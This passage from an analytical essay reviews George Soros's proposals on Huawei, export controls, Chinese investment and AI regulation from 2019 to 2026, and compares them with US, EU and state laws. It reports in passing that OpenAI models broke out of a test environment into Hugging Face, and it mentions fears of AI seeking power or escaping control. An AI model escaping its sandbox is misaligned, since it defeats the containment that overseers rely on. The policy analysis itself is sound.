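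| Section 1260I, December 2019 | The Commerce Secretary | Huawei has resolved or settled the charges against it; rules restrict dangerous imports and exports; the department has reduced other threats as far as possible |

The enacted version was weaker than Gallagher's. His draft required Huawei to have behaved well for five years, which no negotiator could arrange. Under Section 1260I, Huawei could settle the charges, much as ZTE had done, and the other conditions depended mostly on what the US government did. Inside Defense called the provision a "procedural hurdle," which is about right. The president can also dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so a determined president could have found one willing to certify. The act required an annual report on licenses but did not limit them, so Trump could have left Huawei on the list and approved every sale.

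Trump did neither. He signed a first trade deal with China in January 2020, and Huawei stayed on the list. His administration then went further than Soros had asked. Huawei had been designing chips with American software and having them made in foreign factories that used American machines, which the original listing did not prevent. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that it was extending its "direct product rule" to these chips. A factory in Taiwan that used the controlled equipment now needed an American license to make a Huawei-designed chip for Huawei. A second amendment in August covered chips that other companies had designed.

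The rule also did more than Soros's warnings to get Huawei out of British networks. In January 2020, Britain agreed to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In July, it ordered phone companies to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because its security officials thought the rule would force Huawei to replace American technology with parts they could not vouch for.

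The Entity List could also have addressed Soros's broader concern about surveillance. In October 2019, a month after his article, the department listed 28 Chinese organizations over repression in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, came closer to his idea of instruments of control. If the authorities warn an exporter that a buyer may use technology designed for covert surveillance for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter needs a license even if the product is on no control list. But neither measure could stop a Chinese company from selling its own surveillance technology to another government.

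### Building up Ericsson and Nokia

By February 2020 Soros thought the West was fighting "a losing battle" against Huawei's dominance in 5G. This was a change of tone, since Fox News had reported him crediting the United States with a commanding lead five months earlier. He wanted the United States and the EU, or the EU alone, to build up Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland as viable competitors. The proposal was sensible because phone companies barred from buying from Huawei needed another supplier, and few others made a full range of 5G equipment.

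Soros did not say how to build up the two companies. Governments could have offered research grants, cheap loans or guaranteed orders, or bought shares. Five days before his essay, the US attorney general, William Barr, had suggested that the United States and its allies take a controlling stake in one or both companies, a more specific and far more drastic proposal. Within the EU, national governments would generally have needed the Commission's approval for subsidies.

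Congress took up the general idea. The defense act for 2021 allowed the government to fund private alternatives to Huawei, and in 2022 Congress provided $1.5 billion. Much of the program promotes open standards that let phone companies combine equipment from different makers. This differs somewhat from what Soros proposed, because it could help new American suppliers compete with Ericsson and Nokia as well as with Huawei.

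### American money in Chinese companies

In the late summer of 2021, Soros made two proposals, a week apart, about investment rather than technology. In the first, published in the *Financial Times*, he asked Congress to require asset managers to invest only in companies whose governance was transparent and "aligned with stakeholders," and to apply the rule to the stock indexes that pension funds follow. He estimated that funds with $5 trillion automatically copied one global index. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent were among the ten largest holdings in a version of that index for socially responsible investors. Many Americans therefore owned Chinese shares without knowing it.

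Soros's second proposal, in the *Wall Street Journal*, had no governance test and applied specifically to China. He wanted Congress to empower the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US financial markets, "to limit the flow of funds to China." He criticized BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which had advised investors to triple their holdings of Chinese assets and launched investment funds in China. He called this a "tragic mistake" that would lose clients' money and prop up Xi's regime.

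Soros conflated BlackRock's new funds with its investment advice. BlackRock sold the funds to Chinese savers, so they did not move American savings to China, though the advice might have. International Business Times reported BlackRock's reply that its Chinese business helped people prepare for retirement and connected the two economies. When a fund buys Alibaba shares on the stock exchange, the money usually goes to the previous owner, not to Alibaba. Alibaba benefits indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital. Soros cited no estimate of how much this mattered to Xi's government.

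The economist Michael Hudson thought Soros's real motive was profit. He wrote in CounterPunch (2021) that Soros was angry because he could not make the "easy money" in China that he had made from the breakup of the Soviet Union. In an interview with Janata Weekly's *China’s Fortune Cookie Crumbles*, Hudson argued that Soros wanted to starve China of investment until it privatized its economy as Russia did under Boris Yeltsin.

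Hudson based this conclusion on his own reading of what Soros's phrases really meant, and he identified no investment that stood to gain. Soros did criticize Xi's treatment of private companies, but he did not propose in either article to lift the restrictions if China privatized anything. The proposals would also have restricted American investors generally, which makes it less likely that Soros was seeking profits in China. Soros said he was no longer active in the markets, although his family's investment firm was.

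Hudson made a stronger point in CounterPunch's *Soros' Dream* (2021), observing that the governance rule would also stop Americans from investing in many American companies. Facebook might well have been one of them, since Soros had complained that nobody held Zuckerberg to account. Hudson also wrote that China did not need American dollars. If he was right, a ban would have achieved little, which is a better reason to oppose it than Soros's supposed motives.

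The United States already limited some investment in Chinese companies when Soros wrote. In November 2020, Trump banned Americans from buying the securities of companies with links to the Chinese military. In June 2021, Biden replaced the ban with one that also covered makers of surveillance technology and initially named 59 companies. The Treasury enforced it, which makes more sense than having the Securities and Exchange Commission do so, since the commission's main task is to protect investors rather than national security.

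Congress moved slowly on broader restrictions. In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require companies to notify the Treasury of investments in Chinese AI, advanced chips and certain other technologies, but a sponsor stressed that this was not a broad prohibition (Congressional Record, 2023). Scissors (2024) told a congressional commission that American money helping China was "barely monitored, much less restricted." A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 prohibits some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing and requires notice of others. It generally exempts publicly traded shares, so it doesn't cover the index funds that worried Soros.

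### How specific was he?

| Remedy | Who acts? | Under what legal power? | Against whom? | What is required? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdown over 5G (January 2019) | The United States | No answer | Huawei and ZTE | No answer | No answer |
| Keeping Huawei on the Entity List (September 2019) | Congress | The amendments to the defense act | Huawei, and a president who wants to remove it | Certification before removal | Existing penalties for illegal exports |
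| Building up competitors (February 2020) | The United States and the EU, or the EU alone | No answer | Nobody; it would help Ericsson and Nokia | "Viable competitors" | Not applicable |
| Governance rule (August 2021) | Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A new law | Asset managers and indexes | Investment only in well-governed companies | No answer |
| Limit on investment (September 2021) | Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A new law | Investors in China | A limit of unknown size | No answer |

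The Huawei proposal was the most specific, largely because Gallagher and Romney had drafted it. It was also the only one that Congress enacted within months in recognizable form.

### From Huawei to AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Unlike the Entity List, which names particular buyers, these controls covered all of China. Chinese companies could still rent the chips in data centers abroad. A rule addressing this has, since November 19, 2026, required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

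Soros's fear that a president would bargain away export controls looks better founded now than in 2019. In 2025 the second Trump administration extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, adding more than 20,000 companies, as The Wire China reported. Weeks later the administration suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

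The main objection to all such controls is that they speed up the development of China's own industry. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in May 2019 that the company would make more of its own chips or find other suppliers. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory. The memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, on the Entity List since 2022, has also prospered, and The Wire China reported that it was heading for a record stock market listing. Chinese manufacturers that once preferred American chips now have a strong reason to help domestic suppliers improve.

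China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2019. Soros wrote that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had set out in 1987 to copy foreign technology with local researchers. US export controls seriously damaged Huawei, which sold its budget phone brand in November 2020 and saw its revenue fall by almost 29% in 2021. Its 2023 processor arrived three years after the direct product rule cut the company off from the best foreign factories, and the Chinese factory that made the chip still relied on imported machines. By 2024 Huawei had recovered most of the lost revenue. On this evidence, the controls gained the United States several years but gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

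In his essay on nationalism, Soros called China's dependence on American microprocessors its "Achilles heel," but he did not address the objection that China would work harder to end that dependence once the United States had exploited it.

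## Artificial intelligence: from national regulation to doubts about global rules, 2019 to 2026

Soros never said what a law on artificial intelligence should contain. In January 2019 he assumed that open societies would have to regulate the makers of surveillance tools. By June 2023 he believed that only global rules would work and that governments would not agree on any.

### Warnings without a remedy, 2019 to 2022

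Soros said at Davos in 2019 that "open societies need to regulate companies that produce instruments of control." He said this more to explain why open societies were at a disadvantage than to propose a law. He did not say which companies he meant. His description could cover a police camera maker, a facial recognition firm and Google, and a rule written for one would hardly suit the others.

Soros called on defenders of the open society to recognize the danger and form an alliance, but he did not return to regulation. He said the task "can't be left to governments" because they put the freedom of their own citizens ahead of individual freedom in general. That criticism may be fair, but only governments can make companies obey the law.

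He ended the speech by saying that it was possible to "dream of something similar to the United Nations Treaty," presumably meaning the UN Charter of 1945. Soros was describing how the conflict between the United States and China might end, ideally once both Xi and Trump had left power. He was not proposing an AI treaty, and his only allusion to technology in the passage was calling the two countries "cyber-superpowers."

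By 2022 AI had become part of Soros's explanation for the decline of open societies. At the Hoover Institution in January, he used it to explain why American superiority was no longer assured. At Davos in May, he used it to explain why repressive regimes had gained ground since 2001 (Soros, 2022, *Remarks Delivered at the 2022 World Economic Forum in Davos*). He thought the pandemic had made matters worse because tracking people did help against the virus, which made instruments of control look legitimate. He offered no remedy for AI in either speech. At Hoover he hoped somebody less repressive would replace Xi, and at Davos he wanted Ukraine's allies to defeat Putin.

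Researchers still disagree about whether AI favors repressive regimes as much as Soros thought. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Barez, Friend and colleagues find that face-recognition networks, automated censorship and predictive policing amplify authoritarian power. But they see the effect in many kinds of political regime, which fits poorly with his sharp division between open and closed societies. They also want more research on technical safeguards that Soros never discussed, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual.

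*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, takes nearly the opposite view. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the police harass harmless people and provoke a backlash, and if it is high, they miss real threats. In a city of a million people with 100 conspirators, a system that judges 99% of people correctly will catch about 99 conspirators and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. The dilemma is real, but it constrains a ruler only to the extent that he cares about those 10,000 people or fears their anger, and Xinjiang suggests that some rulers can tolerate a great many false alarms.

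### The argument of June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Both events alarmed Soros. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, he ranked AI above climate change and the war in Ukraine as a source of the world's troubles and called himself "instinctively opposed" to it. He compared AI to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," which keeps fetching water until the house floods because the apprentice cannot stop it.

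This was a new fear for him. Hinton worried that machines cleverer than people would seek power for themselves, whereas Soros had always worried about rulers who use machines against their subjects. The essay covers both dangers, and his argument about regulation does not distinguish between them. It runs as follows:

1. Governments need to regulate AI.
2. Anyone who evades the rules gains an unfair advantage, so the incentive to cheat is very strong.
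3. The rules must therefore be enforceable everywhere.
4. A conflict between open and closed societies dominates the world, and the two sides have "radically different views on what needs to be regulated and why."
5. They will therefore not agree on rules that are enforceable everywhere.
6. Global regulation is "unattainable."

Soros's conclusion applies only to global rules. Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?*, which introduced a group of articles including his, went further, stating that Soros thought AI would be "virtually impossible to regulate." That follows only if national rules are worthless, which he implied but did not say. The headline of Mollman's (2023) *Fortune* article, *George Soros says A.I. threatens democracies and helps authoritarians*, was closer to what Soros wrote. The article reported that Soros saw no way to stop the technology, and he did write that he did not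 know how anyone could.

Soros thought the threat AI posed to elections could not wait, but he wrote, "I don't have the answer." The United States would hold elections in 2024, as Britain probably would, and AI was very good at producing disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images).

Texas and California passed laws in 2019 against some deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the weeks before an election. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a phone message imitating Joe Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on disguised caller IDs. California passed a broader law later that year, but a federal judge blocked most of it, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The limits on regulation in these cases came from the US Constitution, so an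 agreement with China would not have changed them.

The elections went better than Soros had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the UK campaign and found no evidence that they had changed the result.

### The European and American plans he passed over

Soros complained that AI was moving much faster than governments. He mentioned Congress and the Biden administration but not the European Union, whose competition officials he had praised in 2018. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. On May 11, 2023, less than four weeks before his essay, two committees of the European Parliament approved an amended draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

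According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the draft banned several uses of AI, including social scoring, live facial recognition in public places, predictive policing based on profiling, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. The committees also classified AI systems meant to influence voters as "high-risk", which carries duties to assess and reduce risks. They required the makers of models such as GPT to disclose that AI had generated the output. IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* reported that the full Parliament adopted this position on June 14 by 499 votes to 28.

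National governments then weakened the draft. The final act, in force since August 2024, lets the police use live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Amnesty International accused the EU of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance." The negotiators also dropped a clause, added by Parliament, that would have stopped European companies from selling banned systems abroad, so the act does not stop a company from selling a foreign government a social scoring system that would be illegal in the EU. That clause would have been the part of the act closest to what Soros said in 2019 about the makers of instruments of control.

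American policy was much less developed. In October 2022 the White House published its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint also said that officials should assess surveillance technology for harm before anyone used it. Soros was probably alluding to the Blueprint when he predicted that Congress would have difficulty enacting "anything like an 'AI Bill of Rights.'" Congress has not enacted one.

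The strongest federal measure came after his essay. On October 30, 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report to the government on their largest models, including the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any known model had used at the time. The order mainly gave officials information, since it did not require a license and could not stop a release.

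### Does a useful rule need worldwide reach?

Many harms can be regulated without global rules. A German ban on police use of facial recognition would protect people in Germany whatever China does. Soros's demand for worldwide rules makes sense for the danger Hinton fears, because an AI system that escaped human control could hurt people far from the country that built it. Only worldwide rules could protect Chinese citizens from surveillance by their own government, but that government would have to consent to them.

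Soros also assumed that the advantage from cheating would be large enough to matter. He had been less worried about such an advantage at Hoover, where he approved of the American decision not to match China's new hypersonic missile because the missile left nuclear deterrence intact. He could have argued that a lead in AI would be more decisive than a lead in missiles, but he did not.

In *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack (2023) made the best case for acting without China. They accepted that Beijing would not cooperate on surveillance and suggested that democracies should admit only products made in compliance with their surveillance safeguards. They were particularly concerned about workers. Citing the consultancy Gartner, they wrote that the share of large employers using digital tools to track staff had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to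 60%. They also proposed limiting patents on surveillance technology to make it less attractive to investors.

The United States already had a similar rule. Since June 2022 it has barred goods from Xinjiang unless the importer proves they were made without forced labor. Such a rule puts pressure on exporters, but customs officers cannot easily see how a foreign factory monitors its workers. It also gives a police force no reason to change its practices, because the police export nothing. The proposal would therefore help Chinese factory workers more than Chinese dissidents.

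The AI Act also relies on market access. Under *Article 2*, it binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Italy encountered the difficulty of enforcing such rules in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had argued that European law did not apply to it, to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it. Export controls on AI chips don't need China's consent either, but they govern only who can buy computing power, not how buyers use it.

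At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. This is evidence against Soros's fourth premise, since rival governments agreed on at least one danger. It does not weaken the rest of his argument, because the declaration set no limits and provided for no inspections.

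The history of arms control supports him only in part. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. The same year both signed a biological weapons ban that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret weapons program. AI falls between the two, because inspectors could find large data centers and count their chips, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives.

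The disagreements have also not followed the division Soros described. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. That September, a White House official told the United Nations that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The UN still held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion that cannot make binding rules, in Geneva in July 2026. Sidgel attended for a Nepalese digital rights group (*Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, 2026).

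### What "democratic oversight" would mean

Soros did not use the phrase "democratic oversight" in the 2019 speech, the two talks of 2022 or the 2023 essay. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the act would strengthen "democratic oversight". People who attribute the idea to Soros are inferring "oversight" from his statement that AI needs regulation, and "democratic" from his general commitment to open societies. Both inferences are reasonable, but they add nothing to what he proposed. He did not name an agency to oversee AI or propose any license, audit or liability rule.

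Soros gave a reason to doubt that elected governments could oversee AI at all, writing that it develops too fast for "ordinary human intelligence" to understand it fully. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials can test what a system does without knowing how it works.

| Proposal | Who acts? | Under what legal power? | Against whom? | What is required? | What follows a breach? |
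|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating makers of instruments of control (2019) | "Open societies" | No answer | Companies that produce such tools | No answer | No answer |
| A settlement like the UN treaty (2019) | The United States and China, under new leaders | A new treaty | The countries that sign | International cooperation | No answer |
| Regulating AI (2023) | No answer | No answer | AI developers, by implication | No answer, except that the rules be "globally enforceable" | No answer |
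| Election deepfakes (2023) | No answer | No answer | "Malicious actors" | No answer | No answer |
| For comparison: Parliament's ban on social scoring (June 2023) | National regulators | The AI Act, once adopted | Sellers and users of such systems | Not to sell or use them in the EU | Fines of up to €40 million or 7% of turnover |

These are his vaguest proposals on technology, and he does not appear to have made any public statement about AI since the 2023 essay.

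The Open Society Foundations have said more than Soros, but their positions are separate from his. He handed control of them to his son Alex in June 2023, days after the essay appeared (Cantrell, 2023, *George Soros hands his $25 billion empire to his 37-year-old millennial son*). In November they joined nine other philanthropies in an AI program that Vice President Kamala Harris had announced. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, wrote that the group would invest at least $200 million, whereas the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances* said the ten had already invested that amount in the field. The program's aims included protecting elections, giving workers more influence over AI and supporting international rules, which Soros had called unattainable five months earlier. Laleh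 Ispahani, who led the foundations' US work, was also more hopeful than Soros, saying that people could still "build accountability" if they acted at once.

### Competitive pressure and the law in late 2026

A national rule can work well and still not last if legislators fear that it will help a rival. Events since 2025 support this argument, which is better than the one Soros made. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he told officials to remove barriers to American dominance in AI. In September 2026, the Speaker of the House was still citing China as a reason for restraint in regulating AI, according to Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026). Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where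 developers share code.

The EU has also eased its AI rules. A law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including AI meant to influence voters, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The reasons for the delay included competition and the fact that many of the technical standards companies need were unfinished. The same law also bans using AI to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

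The EU kept its powers over the most advanced models on schedule. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company just for refusing to hand over information, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over such models.

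American states have passed AI laws despite pressure from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

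The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence."
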